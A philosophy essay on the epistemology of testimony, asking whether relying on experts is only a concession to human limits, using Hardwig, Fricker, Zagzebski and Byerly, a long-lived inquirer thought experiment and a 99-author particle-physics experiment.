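# Would we still need experts if we had unlimited time and resources?

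## Taking an expert's word and finding out for oneself

People learn most of what they believe about medicine, history, physics and distant places from other people. The epistemology of testimony is the branch of philosophy that asks when such beliefs are reasonable and when they amount to knowledge. It also has to deal with the common feeling that taking someone's word is second best to finding out for oneself, and that people settle for it because nobody has time to look into everything.

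Suppose a doctor tells a patient that her irregular heartbeat comes from premature ventricular contractions, early beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. She reasonably believes him, but she may also feel that she has taken a shortcut, and that with a few free years she ought to learn cardiology and read the tracing herself. Many philosophers share this feeling. Neil Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, reports a near-consensus among epistemologists that intellectual self-reliance is valuable, and that seeing things for oneself is better even when another person's word would give the same knowledge. Levy himself thinks lay people who research expert questions are more likely to end up with false beliefs than those who accept what the experts say. If he is right, a few evenings of reading would probably lower the patient's chances of having the right diagnosis, so her unease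 must come from something else.

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any case in which one person tells something to someone else, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. Textbooks, weather reports and a stranger's remark about the bus all count, so long as the hearer or reader may believe the claim because somebody said it. Knowledge that rests on someone's word is second-hand, while first-hand knowledge comes from one's own observation and reasoning. People have less first-hand knowledge than they tend to think. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, quoted in an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, points out that many of us have never seen a baby born, and that most of us have never examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations that show the stars to be far away.

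An expert is someone better placed than the hearer to judge a question, and well enough placed to be likely to get it right. A neighbour who has read one magazine article on heart rhythm is better placed than a patient who has read none, but he doesn't know enough for the patient to choose a treatment on his opinion. Byerly (2023), drawing on Alvin Goldman, uses a related conception of expertise as an individual achievement, which consists of knowing a lot in a domain and having the skills to find out more. Neither definition requires the expert to be right. John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, notes that if only people with true views counted as experts, it would often be impossible, even for the experts, to say who the experts were. It is usually easier to tell who has carried out a long and systematic inquiry, and those people are less likely to be mistaken when the question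 needs such an inquiry.

Deference is believing something because an expert says it, instead of judging the evidence oneself. A patient who defers and never looks into the evidence at all is practising mere deference.

### Hardwig's formula

In Hardwig's account, the doctor has good reasons to believe the diagnosis because he has seen the tracing and knows how to read it. The patient has no such reasons, but if she has chosen her doctor sensibly, she has good reasons to believe that he has them. Hardwig holds that this is enough to make her own belief in the diagnosis rational. The heartbeat diagnosis comes from Hardwig's own list of things he believes without having the evidence, along with the claims that smoking causes lung cancer and that his carburetor needs rebuilding.

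Hardwig means the formula to apply even if B has not carried out the inquiry, lacks the competence to do so, cannot assess the merits of A's evidence, and does not understand how it supports p. He puts himself in this position with regard to relativity physics, having by his own account struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus. He still thinks his belief in it is rational, because in any complex culture more is known that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever know alone. If rational belief required holding the evidence oneself, people would, oddly, become less rational as their culture learned more.

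From this he concludes that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself, a claim he expects to offend. The patient should not diagnose herself, even after reading a little about her heart.

Hardwig's stranger claim is that B has good reasons to believe p but no evidence for it. By evidence he means anything that counts toward establishing that p is true. The doctor's tracing counts, but the case for the diagnosis gets no stronger when the patient learns that the doctor has one. Her evidence establishes only that the doctor knows what he is talking about. A chain of people who each rely on the next also has to end with someone who has looked into the claim for themselves, since no appeal to authority can establish that a claim is true. In a footnote, Hardwig adds a case of conflicting experts. A has evidence for p, C has evidence against it, and B believes p only because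 she trusts A. If B's reasons were evidence for p, they would count against C's. Hardwig thinks that only A's reasons do.

The obvious objection is that B does have evidence. If one in ten patients with her symptoms has the condition, then among a thousand such patients, a hundred have it and nine hundred do not. If doctors like hers announce the diagnosis to 90 per cent of those who have the condition and 5 per cent of those who do not, ninety of the first group and forty-five of the second will hear it. So 90 of the 135 patients who hear the diagnosis have the condition. The patient should therefore raise her estimate of her chances of having it from one in ten to two in three once her doctor has spoken. It would be odd to say that testimony which justifies such a large increase in her confidence in p is no evidence for p. In what has since become the usual vocabulary, Levy says that testimony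 provides higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about what the first-order evidence (here the tracing) supports, and that people can acquire knowledge from it.

Hardwig's arguments look weak against this objection. The doctor's word adds nothing to the evidence that he and the patient have between them, but it adds a good deal to the patient's own. As for the footnote, an expert who learns that an equally careful colleague disagrees does seem to have some reason to look again, and if so, the report of that disagreement has weight of its own. Hardwig saw that the dispute would depend on what "evidence" means, and his paper does not depend on winning it. He asks the objector to grant only that B's reasons depend on A's, which is hard to deny. If the doctor never looked at the tracing, the patient's trust may still be reasonable, but it is no longer based, even indirectly, on any fact about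 her heart.

### Whether trust needs reasons

The formula requires B to have good reasons for thinking well of A. Hardwig says a patient can get these reasons by asking other doctors. This adds a third person, C, to the formula, and C's informed opinion of A gives B grounds for trusting A about p. Hardwig admits that this extends the patient's reliance on experts rather than ending it.

Some philosophers, known as reductionists, find that unsatisfactory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they hold that a hearer may justifiably believe a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons don't ultimately rest on testimony. She must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is new information that takes away her justification for the belief, such as news that the doctor is drunk. Reductionists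 are so called because they think justification by testimony reduces to justification from other sources. The hearer perceives that someone has spoken, remembers how such reports have turned out, and infers that this one is probably true. David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in 1748, when he traced our confidence in witnesses to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and of how reports usually match the facts.

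Global reductionists say the hearer needs grounds, from her own observation, for thinking that testimony in general is reliable. Coady objected that nobody has such grounds. To check what Alice says one relies on Bill, and to check Bill one relies on Carly, so the checking either goes round in a circle or never stops. Checking everything in person would avoid this, but hardly anyone has the time or resources to confirm a fair sample of what people say about history, medicine and biology. An inquirer with unlimited time and resources would not face this last difficulty. Elizabeth Fricker added that testimony in general is the wrong thing to assess, because people are very reliable about which music they like and a good deal less reliable about politics.

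Local reductionists, such as Fricker, therefore ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. A long friendship can supply them, because we have often found that what a friend told us, such as that she had a new puppy, was true. But three-year-olds have no such record of their parents' reliability, and it seems absurd to deny that they learn from what their parents tell them. It also seems reasonable for a traveller to believe a stranger's directions to her hotel, though she knows almost nothing about him. Similarly, the patient may have seen her doctor for years without once being able to check a diagnosis, and her other grounds for trusting him, such as the certificate on his wall or a friend's recommendation, are themselves testimony.

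Non-reductionists do not demand positive reasons. They hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people tell her, and loses it only when she acquires a defeater. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, defended this view by pointing to children. He argued that if trust in others came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as reasoning and experience grow, but it is strongest in small children, and experience restrains it. Reid concluded that nature intends the authority of others to guide our beliefs before our own reason can. The encyclopedia counts Hardwig as a non-reductionist too, because although his formula requires good reasons, he lets B get them from other experts, which a reductionist would not.

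Critics have long objected that default trust licenses gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but she also has no reason to believe it, or even to think that the words mean what they do in English. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to accept it. Defenders of default trust can reply that they don't share her intuition about the notebook. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, goes further. He describes a character called Ted who believes whatever his online sources tell him and knows nothing about their credentials. If the sources are bad, Ted will believe falsehoods. Making him a better judge would fix this, but so would just giving him better sources,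 which is roughly what schools try to do for their pupils. Ahlstrom-Vij infers that blind reliance is not in itself an epistemic problem. His inference depends on the assumption that only true belief and the avoidance of error matter epistemically, and somebody who feels the patient's unease probably thinks that something else matters too.

There are also hybrid views. On one, adults need positive reasons to take someone's word, but children do not. On another, the hearer needs modest reasons, and the speaker must also actually be reliable.

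### Where the ideal of self-reliance comes from

Epistemic self-reliance is the idea that one should believe only what one has established with one's own faculties. René Descartes defended it in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, written around 1628. In the third rule, he tells inquirers to look for what they can clearly perceive or deduce with certainty, and not for what other people have thought, because there is no other way to acquire knowledge. He still thought it an extraordinary advantage to be able to read the ancients, if only to learn what they had already discovered. But he noted that authors contradict one another, and that majority opinion cannot settle a hard question, since a few people are more likely to have found the answer than many. Even if all authors agreed and were right, he argued, a reader who had memorised their proofs but could not solve a new problem would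 not be a mathematician, and would have only learning that is "historical rather than scientific".

John Locke writes in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that we may as well hope to see with other men's eyes as to know by other men's understandings. He says that holding other men's opinions makes us "not one jot the more knowing", even when the opinions are true. He compares them to fairy money, which was gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves and dust when one tries to spend it. Immanuel Kant made "think for oneself" one of three basic rules for avoiding error. His 1784 essay on Enlightenment, which Levy quotes, describes immaturity as "the inability to use one's own understanding without the guidance of others".

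Levy concedes that a string of quotations like this presents a cartoon of what these philosophers thought, and historians have been correcting it. Locke, for example, says that a man who hears that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, and believes it without examining the demonstration, "may yield his assent as a probable opinion". He denies that the man knows it, but only because Locke reserved the word "knowledge" for certainty. *Lockean Social Epistemology*, an article in the *Journal of Philosophy of Education*, argues on these grounds that Locke properly valued what philosophers would now call testimonial knowledge. Kenneth Pearce, in *The Epistemology of Testimony: Locke and His Critics* (forthcoming), rejects the common story that philosophers before Hume were too individualist to think about testimony, and argues that they debated it vigorously.

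Kant's maxim "think for yourself" may also have a narrower scope. Joseph Shieber, in *Between Autonomy and Authority* (2010), argues that it should apply only to philosophical, moral and mathematical matters. On that reading, Kant would not object to a patient believing her cardiologist.

The Scottish philosopher Mary Shepherd, writing in the early nineteenth century, seems to have drawn the line in much the same place. Bartha (2025), in *Shepherd's social epistemology*, reconstructs her view mainly from her attack on Hume's dismissal of miracle reports. Like Reid, she thought that a hearer may take testimony as true by default, without first gathering evidence that the speaker is reliable. This default covers reports of events the hearer has not witnessed, ordinary or extraordinary, but not philosophy. Reid appealed to common sense to support metaphysical principles, whereas Shepherd emphatically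 denied that common sense or universal agreement could justify them. Bartha traces this to her commitment to drawing one's own conclusions. So a philosopher could trust others generously by default and still care about thinking for herself, which suggests that "thinking for oneself" has more than one meaning.

### Self-reliance and self-governance

*Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, by Jonathan Matheson and Kirk Lougheed, sets out the two main meanings of autonomy. The first is self-reliance. Fricker describes the supposed ideal as a person who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. The second is self-governance, or responsibility for one's own beliefs. Linda Zagzebski defines intellectual autonomy in this second sense, as a right or ideal of self-direction in acquiring and keeping beliefs, which requires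 a suitable degree of trust in oneself. Levy calls hers perhaps the best-known account of intellectual autonomy and notes that it is fully consistent with deference to testimony. He adds that Fricker is one of the few who still equate intellectual autonomy with self-reliance. Alessandra Tanesini offers a third account, similar to Zagzebski's, in which an autonomous person responsibly forms, revises and sustains her beliefs in light of her own reasons.

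The patient lost her autonomy when she believed the doctor if autonomy means self-reliance, but she may have kept all of it if it means self-governance. Thomas Scanlon, whom Matheson and Lougheed also quote, allowed in 1972 that an autonomous person may rely on the judgement of others, provided that she can give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and will weigh it against contrary evidence. A patient who asked around before choosing her cardiologist, and who would listen if a second one disagreed, comes near to meeting that standard. How near depends on whether "independent" reasons may include what other people told her, which is the reductionists' question again. Nathan King places the virtue of self-governance between the vices of servility, which is outsourcing one's whole intellectual life, and isolation, which is ignoring what others have worked out.

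Hardly anyone disputes that people should govern their own beliefs, but the ideal of self-reliance is contested. The patient feels she has fallen short of that ideal when she thinks of the cardiology she never studied. Fricker and Zagzebski both deny that self-reliance has real value, at least for creatures like us. It might still have value for creatures with fewer limits. One such creature would be a long-lived inquirer with ordinary human faculties but unlimited time and resources. Another, less like us, is Fricker's superior being, who lacks human cognitive limits and can find out for herself everything she wants to know. Would either of them still have any reason to take another person's word?

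## The argument that reliance on experts is a concession to human limits

Elizabeth Fricker introduced the superior being in "Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy" (2006), a paper that mostly defends taking other people's word. Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, paraphrases its main principle. A hearer properly accepts a claim on trust if and only if the speaker is sincere, is well enough placed to know, and is better placed than the hearer; nobody equally qualified says the opposite; and the hearer recognises all of this. A patient may therefore believe a sincere and competent cardiologist's diagnosis if no other cardiologist disagrees. She may even have to give up her own diagnosis. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, recalls having argued that someone with empirical grounds for thinking another person more expert should abandon even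 a firm opinion and adopt the other's.

The superior being comes in when Fricker considers whether there is anything to regret in living like this. In a passage that Byerly, in *The Special Value of Epistemic Self-Reliance*, quotes, she says that she might regret not being such a person, much as she might regret that she cannot fly or live to be 300. In steps, the argument is this:

1. A superior being could take nobody's word for anything and lose no knowledge by it.
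2. She would be better placed than we are.
3. Only our limits keep us from living as she does.
4. So our reliance on experts is a concession to our limits.

Fricker uses the superior being only as a heuristic for bringing out what we lack, and does not commit herself heavily to the idea that such a being is even coherent. She also thinks that once we take our limits as fixed, it isn't rational to regret relying on experts. A woman may wish she could fly, but since she can't, it would be silly to regret taking the stairs. Similarly, a patient with one working life and a job outside medicine has no reason to reproach herself for believing her cardiologist.

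In the conclusion, "concession" can mean either that we rely on experts only because of our limits or that the knowledge we get this way is second-rate. People wear glasses because their eyes are weak, but someone who reads a road sign through a good pair has read it as well as anyone else. If relying on experts is like wearing glasses, the argument could be sound and the patient would still have no reason to think her knowledge of her heart second-rate. To justify her unease, the argument would have to show that the superior being is better off because she relies on nobody, and not only because she is so good at finding things out.

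It is also hard to see how the superior being could live among other people who know things. The philosopher Richard Foley calls the policy of never taking anyone's word egotism, and Fricker says that her 2006 paper demonstrated its "near-incoherence", since the egotist cannot admit that anyone else knows anything. People can only know what is true, so if I grant that my cardiologist knows I have premature contractions, I have already accepted that I have them, and accepted it because of him.

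The superior being can avoid this trouble by getting there first. By the time the cardiologist speaks she has read the tracing, and she can happily agree that he knows what it says. She isn't refusing his word, since she has no use for it. Anyone slower than she is has to choose between believing him and denying that he knows. (All this assumes that everything she wants to know is open to a lone inquirer in the first place, which is a separate question.)

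### Is she better off for relying on nobody?

Fricker's being has greater powers than we do, and she also lives without testimony. Byerly says that for the comparison to favour her way of living, it must show that a fully self-reliant life is better than one that is not fully self-reliant when every other epistemic value, such as the extent of the person's knowledge, is equal.

Linda Zagzebski denies that reliance on experts is a concession to human limits. She argued against the ideal of self-reliance in a 2007 paper and again in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she summarises the book's conclusion that the epistemological and moral arguments for self-reliance are weak and that philosophers have had no good reason to identify self-reliance with autonomy.

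Zagzebski's main objection starts from a comparison with ethics. An extreme ethical egoist never treats another person's interests as a reason to do anything, unless someone can show her that serving them serves her own. Similarly, an extreme epistemic egoist, as Zagzebski calls her, never treats another person's belief as a reason to believe anything, though his proof might persuade her. Hardly any philosophers defend the ethical version, but many have endorsed the epistemic one, and Zagzebski thinks it appeals to them because it seems to express an ideal of autonomy. She reads Fricker as holding that extreme epistemic egoism is the ideal, but that human beings should settle for a much weaker kind because they would know far too little if they practised the extreme one. C. A. J. Coady (2014), in *Communal and Institutional Trust*, similarly finds it interesting that Fricker uses the phrase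 "intellectual autonomy" for so extreme a position.

Zagzebski then argues that an extreme egoist, who relies only on herself, values her own faculties more than the truth. The egoist has noticed that other people have faculties like hers, and she has no reason to think that hers are generally better. If she still uses only hers, she must be doing so just because they are hers, and she misses a vast number of truths as a result. That makes her an ethical egoist about intellectual matters. She could reply that she does care about the truth and has merely chosen a cautious way of getting it. Zagzebski thinks that using her own faculties would then lead her to trust other people, an argument that depends on what trusting oneself involves.

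This criticism seems right for a human being who refused to believe any doctor, historian or timetable. It less clearly applies to the superior being. She can find out for herself any truth she wants that other people could offer, so she can ignore them without valuing her own faculties above the truth. But this defence also weakens the argument for her way of life, because we can explain everything enviable about her by how much she can find out, and how easily, without mentioning that she does it alone.

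To judge self-reliance separately from knowledge, we need to compare two beings who know exactly the same things. In a footnote, Byerly imagines two omniscient deities, one who gets all her knowledge by herself and another who gets all of hers from the first. Many people will feel that the first deity is in the better position, and Byerly reports that Zagzebski came close to conceding this, also in a footnote.

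The feeling may instead come from picturing the deity who was told everything as unable to find anything out. She would know nothing if her informant had kept quiet, and that is a weakness whether or not self-reliance is a good thing. A sociable deity might have the full powers of discovery but learn half of what she knows by asking a colleague, because she enjoys the conversation. It is hard to say what she would be missing. Zagzebski's description of the self-reliant person, which Byerly also quotes, fits her quite well, since such a person "has no need for authority" but may take a belief on someone's word if she chooses. If the sociable deity is as well off as the one who works alone, then we admire the superior being for being able to do without other people, and it doesn't matter whether she actually does.

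Byerly would say that the sociable deity has missed the achievement of working out the other half. By an achievement he means a success that comes from using one's own ability. In one of his examples, Edward is stuck on a hard Sudoku puzzle and his wife Jen offers to tell him the answer. He refuses, and solves it after a few minutes of intense thinking. Had he let her fill it in, the numbers would have been just as correct, but in a straightforward sense he would not have solved the puzzle. Byerly thinks self-reliance is valuable because some achievements are impossible without it. He does not claim that it is good in itself, and doubts that practising it for its own sake makes much sense.

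Byerly is surely right about Edward, because a completed Sudoku is worth very little apart from the solving of it. But a patient who has had a heart tracing mainly wants to know what is wrong with her, and she might happily give up the achievement of reading it herself in exchange for a reliable answer. More importantly, Byerly's argument gives people a reason to work some things out for themselves, but not everything. His other example is Sally, who has spent five years on a dissertation about the first chapter of Ephesians. She tells her friend Joe the chapter's ten major truths, and he believes her. Byerly says that Sally deserves more credit than Joe for her true beliefs because she was self-reliant. But Sally has constantly read the best commentaries and taken feedback from experts at conferences. Fricker defines a self-reliant person as someone who takes no one else's word for anything.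 By that definition Sally is not self-reliant, and she would probably have understood Ephesians less well if she had been.

That leaves the second premise true as Fricker's argument states it, since anyone would be better placed with the superior being's powers. We lack those powers, but we can envy them without envying her independence from other people. Byerly's examples support the value of doing one's own intellectual work, but people like Sally already enjoy that value while relying on others a great deal.

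### Which limits?

The third premise is that only our limits keep us from living as the superior being does. We have several kinds of limits, and removing one can leave the others in place. Hardwig writes that he cannot gather the evidence for everything he believes because "intellect is too small and life too short". A longer life would remove only the second of these limits.

| Limit removed | What its removal buys | What it does not buy |
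|---|---|---|
| Time | Training in any field she is able to master; a turn at any experiment that one person can carry out | An answer by Friday |
| Money and equipment | Laboratories, telescopes, materials, travel | The skill to use them |
| Talent | Mathematics and techniques that defeat most people | The years needed to apply them |
| Access to places and past times | A view of events that nobody can now witness | The ability to interpret what she sees |
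| Liability to error | Results that need no second check | Knowledge of anything she has not yet looked into |

The superior being is free of all these limits, or at least of as many as she needs to be. The long-lived inquirer is free only of the limits on time, money and equipment. She has an ordinary memory, intelligence and tendency to make mistakes. She can visit any place that people can reach, and she can dig up bones and test them, but she can't go back to see Caesar's murder, and to learn what the conspirators said to one another she has to read what somebody wrote.

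Equipment is of little use without training. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who imagine a layman in an observatory or a chemistry lab. He would not know how to work the instruments, and might well wreck them before he had observed anything. If he did get a result that contradicted the textbook, he would be right to put it down to his own error, as students do. So money helps the long-lived inquirer very little at first. She also needs years of training before a surprising reading gives her some reason to doubt the textbook and not just herself.

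People who say they would check things if they could usually mean that they lack the time. More time would answer the objection that nobody can check a fair sample of what people say. It would do less to answer Coady, who argues that most of the procedures people use to check things for themselves already rely on other people's unchecked word. When philosophers in this tradition appeal to "observation" or "experience", they nearly always include observations that other people made. A person who takes her own temperature, for example, trusts whoever marked the scale on the thermometer. With unlimited time, she could make her own thermometer and calibrate it in ice and boiling water. But she would have to do the same for every other instrument and table of figures she used, and she would first have to notice each place where she was trusting someone.

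Hardwig suspects that unlimited time would not make up for a lack of talent. He thinks he may lack the mathematical ability to get the evidence for relativity physics, however long he tried. His only grounds are his trouble with freshman calculus, and he is cautious about them. One failed course is weak evidence of what someone could learn in three centuries. The long-lived inquirer could take calculus forty times, with different textbooks, and write down what she can't hold in her head. Still, practice narrows differences in mathematical ability but doesn't remove them, and for most people there are presumably arguments that they could copy out perfectly but never follow. If so, the long-lived inquirer will be able to believe some things only on someone's word. The third premise would still be true in her case, but her intellect would be the limit that keeps her from the superior being's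 life.

Longer inquiries also give more opportunities for error. If each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an unnoticed mistake, an inquiry of a thousand steps has only about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A long-lived inquirer who rechecks everything may still miss some mistakes, because someone who misunderstood a technique the first time may well misunderstand it again.

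### An experiment with ninety-nine authors

Hardwig's main example lets us roughly estimate how much a lone inquirer would have to do. It is a particle-physics experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator, which physicists reported in the early 1980s in a three-and-a-half-page article with 99 authors. They were studying charmed particles, which contain a kind of quark called charm and decay almost as soon as they form. They fired a beam of high-energy photons into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles, and photographed the trails. William Bugg, a University of Tennessee physicist who took part, described the work to Hardwig.

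The series of experiments that included this one cost perhaps $10 million. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Around 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. After that the team split into five geographic groups, which looked through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 that involved charm. The West Coast group, with 40 physicists and technicians, spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data.

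Hardwig gives no total, but we can estimate one. If the other groups worked at the West Coast group's pace, the whole analysis took about 180 person-years. Adding 50 for the equipment and 50 for the data collection brings the total to roughly 280, or seven careers of forty years each. A long-lived inquirer who started alone in 1985, when Hardwig's paper came out, would finish in about 2265.

This extrapolation could be too high or too low. Better software might spare her much of the work on the photographs, and she would have no meetings to attend. But the figure covers only improvements to an existing accelerator, and she would have to build one or trust the people who did. The figure also leaves out her training. According to Hardwig, all 99 authors were experimentalists, and none of them could have made any revisions to theory that the results required. Most theoreticians could not have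 run the experiment, and neither group could have designed, built and maintained the equipment. She would need to master all these skills, and with ordinary abilities she might be good at one and hopeless at another.

Some of the work may not be divisible in a way that lets one person do it all given enough time. A single person could sometimes do in fifty years what fifty people do in one, as with looking through photographs. But if a job needs one person at the beam controls while another watches the chamber, a self-reliant inquirer can't do both, however long she has, and will have to design machinery to do one of them. She can't hire an assistant instead, because if he tells her that the cameras were working on Tuesday night and she believes him, she is relying on someone else's word. Unlimited resources therefore help her only so far as they buy things, since employees would make her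 depend on other people again.

Bugg told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment, and that many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. Even the few who drafted it did not necessarily understand the whole procedure. Hardwig calls the case extreme, though not very extreme for particle physics. Over three months in 1983, one leading journal published 42 articles on elementary particles and fields. Five had more than forty authors, and only five had a single author. He adds that most footnotes in any complex research field are appeals to authority, so even an expert is often a layman in her own subject.

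### Whether the result would be worth having

Hardwig also argues that even if someone knew enough and lived long enough to do the experiment alone, there would be "absolutely no point" in her trying, because her results would be obsolete long before she had them. Bugg thought the team's measurement of the particles' lifespan was good, but he expected another group to find a considerably better technique within three years and the paper to stop being of general interest within five.

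If the inquirer hopes to contribute to physics, Hardwig is plainly right, because nobody in 2265 will want a measurement made with 1980s methods. But people who are uneasy about trusting experts usually want to see for themselves rather than publish, so it doesn't matter to them that someone else has a better figure. The lifespan of a charmed particle will be the same in 2265 as it was in 1985. A careful measurement with a wide margin of error remains correct after somebody publishes a narrower one, and the inquirer will know first-hand that the value lies within her margin. She also never runs out of time, so 280 years is not long to spend, and she can learn the better technique and start again if she later wants the more precise value.

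She will never catch up, however, as long as other people keep working. Suppose fifty physicists stay with the question. Every year they add fifty person-years of work and she adds one, so she falls another forty-nine behind. If she lives forever and repeats their results in order, she will eventually get to each result she is able to repeat, but she will never have repeated them all. At every point, other people will know a great deal that she could learn right away by asking and could otherwise learn only much later.

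Some decisions can't wait until we have learned what the experts know. The patient with the irregular heartbeat has to decide this month whether to take a drug, but she would need ten years of study to read the tracing perfectly. Living forever would not let her learn any faster. If she won't take the cardiologist's word in the meantime, she has to decide without knowing what is wrong with her. The superior being doesn't have this problem if we imagine her as quick as well as able, and Fricker's argument seems to work only if she is quick. Otherwise she too would lose knowledge by refusing testimony, at least for a while, and the first premise would be false.

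Zagzebski's objection therefore applies to the long-lived inquirer, even if it doesn't apply to the superior being. In 2265 she has her own rough measurement, and the library has several better ones. If she wants the truth about charmed particles, she should look those up. If she refuses because other people made them, she seems to care more about her own faculties than about the answer. She can keep her own first-hand figure and also accept the better one on other people's authority, but then she is still relying on experts after 280 years. Agreement between the two figures would be a good reason to trust those people about the next particle.

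### Knowledge that nobody holds alone

The division of labour in the experiment raises a question about who, if anyone, knows the result. Hardwig reduces it to a chain of five people:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m, then o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o, then p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

A might be an engineer who knows that the cameras were properly aligned, and B an operator who knows the energy of the beam. C trusts A about the cameras and infers that the lengths of the trails in the photographs are accurate. D trusts B about the beam and C about the trails, and uses both to work out how long the particles lived. E reads D's article. Hardwig supposes that this is the only way to know how long the particles lived, and that nobody who knows it has personally checked the cameras, the beam or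 the trails. Does anyone then know how long the particles lived?

One could say that nobody knows p, but that would mean denying that cooperative science produces knowledge, and Hardwig doesn't find this option attractive. He offers two alternatives. Perhaps D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it. Or perhaps only the community of five knows p, so D should say "we know" and never "I know". He thinks this second answer may be easier to accept because it preserves the old idea that a knower must understand what she knows and have the evidence for it, though the knower is then no longer a person.

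The chain is a persuasive account of how human beings do physics, but it weakens Fricker's argument less than it may seem to. The logic of the five lines would allow one person to align the cameras, measure the beam, and draw both inferences. Five people do it because each has one career and one set of skills. Hardwig acknowledges such limits when he writes that researchers could not verify one another's work "if only for reasons of time and expense". He calls complete intellectual independence a romantic ideal and thoroughly unrealistic, and Fricker could agree, because her third premise is that our limits put it out of reach. His stipulation that there is no other way to know p describes our situation, but it would not hold for the superior being.

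The long-lived inquirer is a less clear case. She can do the work of A, B, C and D in turn, but with an ordinary memory she can't hold all their evidence in mind at once. Suppose she aligns the cameras in year 40 of the project and does the final calculation in year 280. By then she has probably forgotten the details of the alignment and has only a notebook in which she recorded that the cameras were straight. Like D, she does not possess the evidence for m. She trusts the notebook in much the way D trusts C, except that she is probably more confident that its author was honest.

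## What an inquirer can learn only from other people

If the long-lived inquirer doubts her notebook, she can go back to the laboratory and align the cameras again, but she can't go back to last night's concert. Fricker uses the example of two friends, only one of whom went to a concert, to show how someone can be better placed than her hearer without being more skilled. The friend who went may have no musical training, but she was in the hall. If she says that the pianist played two encores, the other has good reason to believe her and no way of hearing them for herself.

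Cases like this are the best reply to the claim that we rely on others only because life is short, since more time would not help the friend who stayed at home. An example shows that the long-lived inquirer would still need other people if it involves something she could learn by being told but could never find out alone. It shows the same of the superior being only if someone with no human limits could not find that thing out alone either. Otherwise, the example only adds another human limit to the reasons we rely on others.

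### Events that left few traces

Biola University's *Learning from Others* quotes a passage of the *Confessions* in which Augustine lists things he believed without having seen them, including events of world history, cities he had never visited, what friends and physicians told him, and who his parents were. He thought that "unless we did believe them we should be unable to do anything".

The long-lived inquirer can shorten this list. She can visit the cities, and she can investigate her parentage, for which Augustine had only other people's word. After a few decades re-establishing genetics in her own laboratory, she can compare her DNA with that of her supposed parents, if she can get a sample from them. A lone inquirer can therefore now discover some facts that people could once learn only by being told, and others may become discoverable in the future.

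How much she can learn about world history depends on what traces each event left. A volcanic eruption leaves ash that she can dig up and date. A concert leaves ticket stubs, a piano slightly out of tune, and the audience's memories, but little in the hall shows whether there were two encores or three. She can also use a document as a trace without believing its author. If a senator wrote a letter denying any part in a plot, she can infer that he thought somebody suspected him, whether or not the denial was true. But she can't learn from the letter what the plotters said to one another.

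She can build recorders and put one in every hall to capture future concerts, although she will fall further and further behind in listening to them, as she did with the physicists' results. The recorders can't capture a concert that took place before she built them, or anything that happened before she was born. She can never hear last night's encores, because she wasn't in the hall and no amount of future time will change that.

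It is harder to find something that the superior being could learn only from other people. If she can find out everything she wants to know, she must either have been at the concert or be able to work out what happened from what is left. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined something like the second possibility, an intellect that knew the position of every particle and all the forces at work, and could calculate the past as well as the future. If the laws of physics allow such a calculation, information about the encores remains in the faint warmth of the walls, though no human being could ever recover it. If they don't, she would need to have been present in a great many places at once. In either case, she wouldn't have to take anyone's word for what happened. The concert shows that the long-lived inquirer can't learn everything on her own, but in the superior being's case it only restates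 that human beings can't get to the past.

### What other people think and feel

A cardiologist depends on his patient for some of what he knows. He can see from the ECG that her heart has beaten early, but many people never notice their premature contractions, so he asks her whether she feels them, since she is better placed to know. Asking is the usual way to learn what someone feels, thinks or intends to do, and the long-lived inquirer would have to find a substitute for it.

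An inquirer could learn some of what people feel and think by watching them. If a woman winces whenever she lifts her arm, her shoulder is probably sore, and someone who followed her for a year could learn a good deal about her intentions from what she went on to do. But a bus passenger thinking about the sea may look exactly like one thinking about supper, and many thoughts never lead to any action.

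Measuring the brain seems more promising. Suppose the inquirer builds a scanner and notices a pattern that appears in some people but not others. To find out whether the pattern goes with a burning pain or a dull ache, she would naturally scan people while they tell her what they feel. She could then scan a new person without asking him anything, but she could trust the result only as far as she trusts the people whose reports she used to calibrate the scanner.

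She could calibrate it on herself instead. She burns her finger, records the pattern in her brain, and looks for the same pattern in other people. She doesn't have to take anyone's word, but she does have to assume that other brains work much as hers does, which she can partly test by studying their anatomy. That assumption seems safe enough for burnt fingers. It is less safe for more particular thoughts, because her neighbour's memory of his grandmother's kitchen probably looks nothing like her memory of her own grandmother's kitchen. She could try to learn his patterns one at a time by noting what he is looking at whenever each one appears. That might take centuries, but the people she wants to know about don't have unlimited time, and her neighbour will be dead in forty years.

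The inquirer could perhaps treat some remarks as measurements, but not the more informative ones. A doctor might hear "it burns" much as he sees a wince, as a thing people do when they are in pain, and he could then claim to have observed a symptom without taking anyone's word. But when the inquirer's neighbour says that he has decided to leave on Thursday, his words are useful to her only because he knows what he has decided and is being honest about it. If she has recorded that nineteen of his last twenty announcements turned out to be true, she has an excellent reason to believe him. She is still relying on his testimony, though carefully, with the kind of reason that local reductionists ask every hearer to have.

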